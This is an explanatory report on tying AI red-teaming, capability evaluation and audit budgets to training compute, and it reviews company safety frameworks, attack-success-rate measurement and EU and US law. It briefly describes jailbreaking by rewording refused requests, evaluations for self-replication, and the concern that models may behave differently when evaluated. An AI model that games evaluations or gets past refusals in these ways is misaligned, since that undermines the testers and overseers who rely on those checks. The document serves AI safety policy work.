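# Scaling red-teaming and audit budgets with a model's training compute

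## What is budgeted, and what it is measured against

Developers of large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and some let outside organisations do the same. The testing budget is the people, time, computing power and money this work takes. Some researchers and policies call for the budget to grow with the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Some proposals would reserve a constant percentage of computing power for testing, while others would add a new round of tests each time training compute has grown by a set factor. Their shared rationale is that more training compute tends to give a model more abilities, which leaves testers more to search.

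### Red-teaming, capability evaluations and audits

Red-teaming is the search, by people or programs, for inputs or situations that make a model fail or misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A red-teamer might, for example, keep rewording a request for malicious code until a chatbot that first refused it complies, which is called a "jailbreak".

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring that makes results for different models comparable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes red-teaming from capability evaluation by how adversarial the exercise is, since red-teamers imitate a particular kind of attacker. The brief also separates tests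 of a model's maximal capability, before the developer adds safeguards, from tests of the safeguards themselves. To test maximal capability, testers may train the model further or surround it with software tools, while to test safeguards they mostly work with prompts. A developer can therefore know quite precisely what its model can do and still have little idea how hard its refusals are to get past, and money spent on measuring capability does not cover testing the safeguards.

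Some capability evaluations take few resources because they rely on earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative assessments, which compare a new model with one already tested. For example, if the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, that is some evidence that it poses no greater biological risk. This matters for any rule that ties testing to size, because a model can be larger than its predecessor without being more capable in the areas that worry testers.

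It is less clear what an hour of red-teaming achieves. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming, so two developers who both report a thousand hours may have counted different activities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears. They rarely include a baseline, such as what the same people could have done with a web search, so they don't measure how much the model added. Researchers measure that with uplift studies, which compare people working with the model to a control group working without it. These studies have their own budget, mostly in human participants.

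An auditor examines a model or its developer and reports whether they meet stated requirements. Unlike red-teaming, which finds failures, an audit produces a conclusion for other people to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months running their own capability tests and limited red-teaming through the model's ordinary API. At the second, they work for months or longer, red-team more extensively, repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations and interview staff across the company. The two highest levels involve continuous oversight, and neither was feasible when the paper was published.

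Red-teaming is one part of an audit. Much of the rest, such as reading decision records and checking whether the company followed its own release procedure, has no obvious link to the model's size. A company with a chaotic release process needs a longer audit than one with an orderly process, even if both trained their models with the same compute.

### Training compute and its relatives

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

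C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) explains that the backward pass involves two calculations, each requiring about as much computation as the forward pass. A full training step therefore requires roughly three times as much computation as running the model, or about six operations per parameter.

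In its guidelines for companies that must report their training compute, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5×10^22 FLOP. It restricts the formula to "some dense" models, meaning those that use every parameter to process every token. The guidelines also allow a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. For an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation, this gives about 10^23 FLOP.

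Under these guidelines, developers need not count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming as training compute, so a ratio of testing to training compute does not count the same operations on both sides. The Commission also accepts a 30% error in the estimate of training compute. A testing share reported as 0.1% could therefore be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.14%, which seems tolerable for a rule of this kind.

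The base of a ratio can also be effective compute, which adjusts raw FLOP for the better algorithms researchers keep finding, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a run of 10^26 FLOP with that method counts as 2×10^26 in effective compute, measured against the old method. The adjustment may be large. One informed guess, in the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, is that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, with more training compute and more spending on data making up the rest.

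Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses after training, while it answers a question or works on a task. It counts toward the testing budget, because testers use it whenever they run the model, and the model can appear more capable when they use more. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave models different token allowances on hacking tasks. It estimated each model's "time horizon", here the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual allowance.

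### Attack success rate

Red-teamers often sum up their results as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that studies typically compute this as the fraction of attack goals reached rather than, as the name suggests, the fraction of attacks that work. They also note that "reached" can mean success on the first try or on any of several hundred. If a single try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, this comes to 98%.

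The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one published attack had a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model and an established rival had 31%. The first rate counted the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the second counted a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, without any specialised attack. They drew 50 responses to each request with the randomness set very high, and the model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had scored 88% on that model, but the scoring system was different, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

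Scoring also adds error. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and an automated judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured success rates can still be 46% and 60%, if the judge's errors are more often misses for the first system and false alarms for the second. An attack success rate therefore depends on the testing budget and the judge as well as the model. Without the number of tries, it is very little help in deciding how much testing a model needs.

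### The units of a testing budget

A testing budget can be stated in people, working hours, queries, tokens, GPU-hours (one specialised chip running for one hour), money or calendar days. Official texts, such as the EU's Code of Practice, tend to list several of these together. The Code is a rulebook that developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must give the staff responsible for risk human, financial and computational resources, and access to information. For outside evaluators, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring adequate access, information, time and other resources such as compute and staffing.

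It would be convenient if these converted into one another, but at each step the exchange rate depends on something else.

- Queries into tokens: a query can be one short question or the start of a task on which the model works for hours.
- Tokens into FLOP: the cost of a token depends on the number of parameters, which outsiders often do not know. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, observe that even developers often cannot tell how much compute they have used when they query another company's closed model, and have to estimate it.
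- FLOP into GPU-hours: this depends on the chip. With the European Commission's figures for peak speed and utilisation, 10^23 FLOP take about 185,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips and about 56,000 on the newer H100.
- GPU-hours into money: a developer that owns its chips faces a different cost from a tester who rents them, or who pays a listed price per token.
- Money into people: the experts have to exist and be willing. When the EU gained powers to demand access to advanced models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. More chips would not have given it a thirty-seventh.
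- People into calendar days: ten testers working for a week cannot always do what one tester does in ten weeks, because some findings build on earlier ones.

Even when budgets are measured in the same unit, equal totals are not always equivalent, because it can matter how the total is divided among runs. AISI has a simulated computer network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely. No model did so with an allowance below 30 million tokens. Twelve separate runs of 2.5 million tokens use the same total, but on this evidence all twelve would have failed.

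Brundage and colleagues estimate audits in both money and time, as real contracts probably do. They estimate that an audit at their lowest level takes several weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the second level costs $1 million or more, "with very high uncertainty". They expect automation to lower these costs, but higher stakes may justify using more computing power on audits, which could cancel the savings.

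### Fixed floor, fixed share, growth trigger

A fixed floor sets a minimum amount of testing, regardless of model size. A fixed share sets the testing budget at a constant percentage of training compute or spending. A growth trigger requires a new round of testing each time training compute or effective compute grows by a set factor.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and tests it with 10^23, a thousandth of that. Its next model has twice as many parameters (a trillion, up from 500 billion) and is trained on twice as many tokens, so training takes 4×10^26 FLOP. Testers let each model work for 50 million tokens per run. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so one run takes about 5×10^19 FLOP on the first model and 10^20 on the second.

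| Model and rule | Test compute (FLOP) | Share of training compute | Runs it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10^23 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| Successor, fixed floor | 10^23 | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| Successor, fixed share | 4×10^23 | 0.1% | 4,000 |
| Successor, fourfold trigger | a new round of unstated size | not set | not set |

Under the floor, testing's share of training compute falls by three quarters and the number of runs halves, because each run on the larger model takes twice as much compute. But the choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the developer had set its floor at 2,000 runs, the successor would need 2×10^23 FLOP of testing, or 0.05% of its training compute.

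The fixed share quadruples the test compute but only doubles the number of runs. A developer could also meet it with automated attacks and never hire a human red-teamer, unless the rule covers spending as well as compute.

The fourfold trigger requires the developer to test again but doesn't specify how much testing to do. It also needs a reference point. Two successive doublings of training compute set off the trigger if the developer compares each model with the last one that went through a full round, but not if it compares each model only with its immediate predecessor. A policy can combine the forms, for example by using a trigger to set when testing happens and a floor or share to set how much.

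A growth exponent is the power to which a budget formula raises model size or compute. An exponent of 1 means the budget grows in proportion to that quantity, and a smaller exponent means it grows more slowly. In the fixed-share example, test compute has an exponent of 1, while the number of runs has an exponent of 0.5 because it doubles when training compute quadruples (4^0.5 = 2).

Researchers can also measure such exponents, including for quantities other than training compute. AISI compared the number of tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled human would take, and found an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 in hacking and software engineering. A task ten times as long would therefore take about five to ten times as many tokens. This relationship is only approximate, since the institute's own rule of thumb (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long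 one) is steeper. If a successor model can attempt tasks that long, the 50 million tokens per run in the example may be too few, and both the 1,000 runs under the floor and the 4,000 under the share would shrink accordingly.

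## Proposals to reserve a fixed share for testing

Few people have proposed a fixed share specifically for testing. Most of the well-known percentages are for safety research, which includes both making models behave well and testing whether they do, so a developer could meet such a percentage without doing any red-teaming.

### Shares for testing and audits

A set of draft rules posted to an online forum on AI alignment contains the most direct request for a testing share. The rules aim to prevent the AI equivalent of a laboratory leak, an accident during training, before the developer has released anything. They set two thresholds on the compute behind a model. Above the lower "Frontier" threshold, state or international inspectors must oversee the training run, and they receive a fixed fraction of its total compute budget to do so. They test for dangerous capabilities at various points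 during the run and can pause it at any time. Above the higher "Horizon" threshold, training is forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board finds the safety case convincing and the international parties agree unanimously. The rules do not specify the fraction or the FLOP values of the thresholds.

Under the rules, models below the Frontier threshold can be evaluated after training, as long as their outputs haven't yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Above the threshold, the training run itself may be dangerous, so a test at the end could come too late. Reserving a fixed share for testing would also spare inspectors from negotiating a new budget for every larger run, though that argument doesn't appear in the rules.

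The thresholds rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause, and fall when someone discovers a more efficient way to train. Because the fraction reserved for testing stays fixed, a new method that halves the compute needed for a given level of capability also halves the inspectors' compute for a model at that level, even though the model is no safer.

Reserving a fixed fraction also leaves a gap when a developer fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. The thresholds count all the compute used to train a model, including any earlier model it builds on, but the fraction applies only to the current run. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP fine-tuning a model that took 10^26 to train, and the fraction is 1%. The run is over the threshold because the original training counts toward it, but the inspectors get only 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of what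 they had for the original model. Applying the fraction to the total would solve this, but the inspectors would then need about as much compute as the fine-tuning run itself.

*Safety standards*, another forum post, does give a percentage. In its example, the developer of a system capable of autonomous replication would have to spend at least 5% of the training costs on information-security audits, over one month, before deploying it. Such a system could run copies of itself and earn enough to pay the computing bills. The figure illustrates what a safety standard looks like, and the post doesn't defend it. The requirement depends on what the system can do rather than on an amount of compute, and the audits would mainly check whether outsiders could steal the model, not how it behaves.

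For red-teaming, the same post instead suggests a minimum dollar amount that the developer spends on outside auditors over a set number of months. If the auditors find a hazard of a specified kind, the developer tries to fix it and pays for another round, repeating this until the auditors find none. The total cost therefore depends on how many failures the model has, not on what it cost to train.

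### Shares for safety research

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known call for reserving a share of resources in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024. They ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This would cover nine areas, including robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and defences against misuse. Only two of the nine, evaluating dangerous capabilities and evaluating alignment, are clearly about testing, and for these they ask for better methods rather than more hours with existing ones.

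Their main reason is the imbalance between safety research and other AI research. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety, and they argue that training bigger models will not solve the open problems by itself. This supports spending much more on safety, but it doesn't establish that the share should be a third. The paper also reports that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. If research budgets grew at the same rate, safety spending would have to triple every year to maintain that share.

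In the best-known pledge of this kind, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its new Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. The pledge was for research, not for testing OpenAI's products. It also didn't reserve a fixed share of OpenAI's future compute, because the 20% applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. Once the company had four times as much compute, the full pledge would amount to only 5% of the total.

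OpenAI did not honour its promise of 20% of its computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They told Fortune that the team never came close to 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

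The wording made the pledge hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was not yet behind when it disbanded the team in May 2024, although disbanding it is hard to reconcile with any reading. Two of the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then described an approach to safety that put much more emphasis on testing models under development. A company can evidently cut its safety research and expand its testing at the same time, so readers can infer little about one from the share reserved for the other.

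### Compute shares in the 2026 debate on pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" AI development, meaning to control its speed. Pacing would free compute now used to make models more capable, and some of the proposals that followed include plans for using that compute.

The most specific figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests, for example, that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for work on capabilities. The safety minimum would start at around 5% and rise as regulators learned to administer it. Since safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from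 the safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its rivals.

None of the 25% is set aside for testing, but companies could meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, some of which test models. Either way, the increase in safety compute would be large. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Research is only part of Anthropic's total compute use, so by that estimate a quarter of the total would be more than four times what it now uses for safety.

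Commenters on the AI Futures Project post doubted that anyone could enforce these minimums. One argued that no existing law lets the government dictate how companies divide their compute, and that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another pointed out that companies voluntarily grant the only outside auditors this sort of access, so a company could narrow it as soon as an audit threatened to constrain training. The second objection seems more serious for any percentage-based rule, because someone has to be able to measure both the compute used for safety and the total.

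Other proposals and agreements don't set a ratio. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, the government should encourage companies to move compute and staff into safety work or into wider use of existing models. IFP doesn't specify how much in its definition of this policy, which it calls pacing. It also asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models, but that sum would not grow with the models. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring and independent audits but, as Gan notes, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

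Proposals for a levy on compute are even less developed. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research, and the AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the possible tools without detailing one. Neither earmarks the money for evaluators. If a levy did, someone other than the developer would choose the tests, which is an important difference from a reserved share.

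Gan also asks whether the share should be constant. In his economic model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. If 5% goes to safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising the share to a constant 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the chance to 57.7%. A share that starts above a third and falls back to 5% takes the same amount of compute from customers but lowers the chance to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk for the rest of the period.

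The 75% and the link between research and safety are both assumptions, so these figures indicate a direction at most, and that direction may not hold for testing. Red-teaming results mostly concern one model and lose much of their value when the developer replaces that model. A testing budget spent mainly at the start would leave the last and most capable models with the least scrutiny.

### Arguments for a proportional budget

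More training compute brings extra abilities, some of which surprise even the developers, and Bengio and colleagues note that people often discover them only after release. A testing budget fixed at last year's level would therefore cover a shrinking share of what the model can do. This is a good reason to increase the budget, but not necessarily in proportion to compute, since four times the compute need not bring four times as many behaviours to check.

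Spending more on testing doesn't guarantee better tests, and may only buy more of the same kind. Bengio and colleagues describe current evaluations as spot-checks, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They add that advanced models might behave differently under evaluation.

Failures also do more damage when a model is more capable and more people depend on it. One reader of the AI Futures Project post compared this to banking, where capital requirements grow with a bank's importance to the financial system. This comparison supports matching the testing budget to the possible damage, but training compute is only a rough proxy for that damage. A smaller model that helps run a power grid may need more testing than a larger one that writes advertisements.

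The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to regulate risk directly, for instance by requiring each company to keep its chance of causing existential catastrophe below 1% per month. It thinks that holding research compute to a constant percentage slows development mostly at low levels of capability, where extra time is least valuable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from an AI safety organisation, is sceptical of caps on risk. It expects the real risks to be so high that any assessment showing a company below the legal limit would almost surely be wrong. If so, there is a case for the cruder fixed percentage. The AI Futures Project grants that compute shares are easier to verify than judgements of risk, and that a government would find it harder to use them against a company it dislikes.

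A third argument is that attackers gain computing power too, so testers fall behind if their budgets don't grow. *Safety standards* includes a similar idea in its definition of a capability, which is whatever someone with full access to the system and a budget below some limit could make it do. The limit depends on how much real people would have reason to spend. On this view, the testing budget should follow the attackers' budget, which can rise long after training ends, for example when people keep finding new uses for a model they can download.

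The post concedes that developers and auditors may never be able to compete with a whole industry trying to get biotechnology work out of a future model. It proposes extrapolating from what companies achieved with earlier models, which takes far fewer people.

The shortage of experts is a problem for proportional rules generally. If training costs $1 billion, the 5% in the example from *Safety standards* comes to $50 million, to be spent on security audits within a month. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a months-long audit with extensive red-teaming would cost $1 million or more. Security audits are different work, but it is hard to see who would carry out even $25 million worth of them in four weeks.

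A small share looks affordable next to the cost of the training run. The AI Futures Project would start with a share small enough that little is lost even if companies in effect spend all of it on capabilities. Redwood Research argues that if extra progress is worth less to a developer the further ahead it is, a stronger developer that cares about the risks will give up more speed for safety. Rivals pick up many of that developer's advances, which weakens the effect.

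In Gan's model, compute for testing must still be taken from either customers or capability research, and Anthropic has told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. The refusal of the Superalignment team's requests for compute suggests that a voluntary promise can fail under that kind of pressure.

A required percentage can become a maximum in practice, even when companies comply with it. Under a 5% rule, a testing team that wants 8% has to explain why the official figure is too low, whereas without a rule it would only have to explain what it hasn't tested yet. Raising the minimum in steps, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would help, but only if the regulator keeps raising it after the first step.

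### A larger budget or better techniques

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways to make a developer's AI safer. One is to increase the safety budget, meaning how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. The other is to improve the techniques, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety. In the earlier example, 10^23 FLOP was enough for 2,000 test runs on the first model. A method that exposed the same failures in 200 runs would help as much as a tenfold increase in the budget. A fixed share would not reflect this improvement, because it measures the compute that testers use rather than the failures they find.

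The two kinds of improvement work well together when the developer chooses whichever measures reduce risk most for their cost. That is plausible if the developer shares the concern, or if worried employees can negotiate and pick the measures themselves. It is much less plausible when the pressure comes from regulators or a public with different beliefs, because the developer has reason to do whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Redwood Research warns that the extra effort can go to "safety theater".

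A developer could meet a compulsory testing share by repeating automated attacks that it already knows the model resists, and its accounts would show nothing wrong. Redwood Research suggests pushing companies to take particular actions, considering how easily outsiders can verify them, and favouring techniques that still work when the company applying them isn't very sincere. For testing, that might mean requiring specific tests whose results an outside evaluator can reproduce, whatever share of the training compute they need.

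## Policies and laws that tie testing to growth in training compute

Two of the first companies to publish safety frameworks tied testing to growth in compute rather than giving it a fixed share of resources. Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and three months later OpenAI announced that it would test after every twofold increase. Both companies have since dropped these triggers. Lawmakers also use training compute, but mostly to decide which developers a law covers.

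### The original triggers

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because developers can keep improving a model with fine-tuning or better tools. It planned to track effective compute by results, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, rather than by counting operations.

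Testers looked for early signs that a model could make a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or that it could copy itself and survive without human help. A model with a 50% success rate on a list of self-replication tasks would have moved into the next risk class.

Anthropic used the fourfold trigger to limit how far a model could overshoot a danger threshold between tests. It aimed to choose warning signs that would appear at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. A model that reached this warning level just after passing its tests would have at most four times that compute by the next round, so its effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reached the threshold. Training could continue within that margin during testing. With the same buffer, a twofold trigger would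 leave a factor of three, and a sixfold trigger would leave no margin. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling.

This reasoning concerns when to test, but Anthropic's 2023 policy also had two clauses on how thoroughly to test. The first treated a model as dangerous if it had the abilities in question either immediately or after further work, such as fine-tuning, that cost less than 1% of the training cost. To rule out the danger, testers had in principle to consider improvements up to that limit, which rose in proportion to the training cost. The second clause expected world-class experts to spend "at least many dozens of hours" red-teaming each topic before Anthropic released a model in the next risk class. The policy therefore combined a trigger based on compute growth with something close to a fixed percentage of training cost and a fixed minimum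 of expert hours.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a tighter trigger and no calendar limit. OpenAI would evaluate "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In a shorter statement quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI specified that the doubling rule applied during training runs.

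The tests covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI planned to run them on versions without safeguards, including some fine-tuned for a particular misuse, and then again with the safeguards in place. Growth in compute triggered these evaluations but not the audits, in which independent auditors would reproduce the results or review the methods. An internal advisory group or the company's leaders would decide how often audits took place.

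*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced. Under the framework, developers start with cheap benchmarks and run a full evaluation once a model exceeds a set score. They then repeat the full evaluation at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one fully evaluated.

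### How the companies loosened and dropped them

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, keeping the fourfold trigger but extending the calendar limit from three months to six. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over "more comprehensive testing and improving methodologies".

The company had also found that it was not fully following its own rules. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) discloses that the most recent evaluations before the revision finished three days late, which gave testers time to improve their methods. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

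Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, but the missing buffer seems more serious than the three days because the case for a factor of four depended on it. Anthropic conceded that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, and said it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

The 2024 revision removed the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer. In their place, Anthropic promised to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling would affect its models. It reasoned that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

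The trigger originally obliged Anthropic to test, but it later also determined when Anthropic could stop testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, quotes a later version of Anthropic's policy that began with a preliminary assessment. A comprehensive assessment followed only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have undergone one. This meant either a gain on automated tests in risky domains equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary unless the official in charge of the policy decided that it was.

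Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the compute trigger. Under version 3.4, in effect since July, it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which is a looser calendar limit than before. The company now uses its own judgement instead of a compute factor to decide when to add a separate analysis. It adds one when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

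Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem: if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explains why the company no longer makes unconditional promises to pause, but it has little to do with how often to test. In a more relevant passage, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, which makes it hard to calculate how far apart tests can safely be.

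The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and it worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That is a fair defence of dropping the fourfold trigger, given how little Anthropic could establish about the buffer it was based on.

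OpenAI had dropped its compute-growth trigger earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include every frontier model released to the public, major new agents used only inside the company, and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. Growth in compute isn't among the examples.

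OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it was releasing better models more often. The accompanying post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, adds that improvements sometimes come without major new training runs. OpenAI used this to argue for automated evaluations that could keep up with frequent releases, backed by occasional "deep dives" by experts. It is at least as good an argument against waiting for training compute to double before testing again.

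The 2025 framework may not last much longer. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising it after its Astra model neared the highest danger threshold for hacking. New monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%, though this compute is used to watch models rather than to test them before release. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

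By December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework did not set an amount of compute growth that would trigger a new risk assessment. Version 3.0, as METR quotes it, calls for an assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company reasons that a material change in capability may undermine the earlier case for accepting the risks. It checks for such changes by running automated benchmarks, for instance when it completes a training run.

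Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had rules on when to evaluate, but only Anthropic's and Naver's rules included a growth factor. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risks every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It used the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. Microsoft timed evaluations by stage of development, with a six-month limit. Magic, a coding company, promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on a programming benchmark. Two months after METR's comparison, Anthropic dropped its growth factor.

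### What compute decides in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. Above the threshold, the developer must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but a further hundredfold increase in compute doesn't trigger a stricter class of duties.

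In the clauses of the Code of Practice that METR quotes, signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". The Code suggests defining these by measures such as training compute, time, stages of development or the compute used to run the model. A signatory could use a fourfold increase in training compute as a trigger but doesn't have to. The lighter evaluations need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

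The developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and another if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks is no longer valid. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a developer can use this freedom. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. Under the framework, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

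The Code's rules on depth are more demanding. Full evaluations must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", meaning the best available methods for bringing out what a model can do. These methods include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its test-time compute, according to the clause as quoted by METR. Evaluators must also have adequate time, computing power and staff, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

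These clauses regulate the testing budget more directly than any trigger does, but they don't tie it to training compute. Adequate resources for a few narrow tests could be modest even for a very large model. A state-of-the-art standard rises as testers find better methods, whether or not anyone trains a larger model.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP therefore exceeds the European threshold but not California's. Under the clauses METR quotes, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. It must also send summaries about risks from its internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency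 Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

SB 53 lets each developer set the amount of testing in a framework that it writes and publishes, but requires the developer to follow that framework. This may discourage precise promises. A company that wrote "every fourfold increase" in compute into its legal framework could break the law by testing a few days late, while one that promised to test after "material" changes could more easily argue that it had complied. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for legal compliance, so they could still make stricter promises in their voluntary policies, but neither has brought back a compute trigger.

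New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but doesn't require more testing as compute grows.

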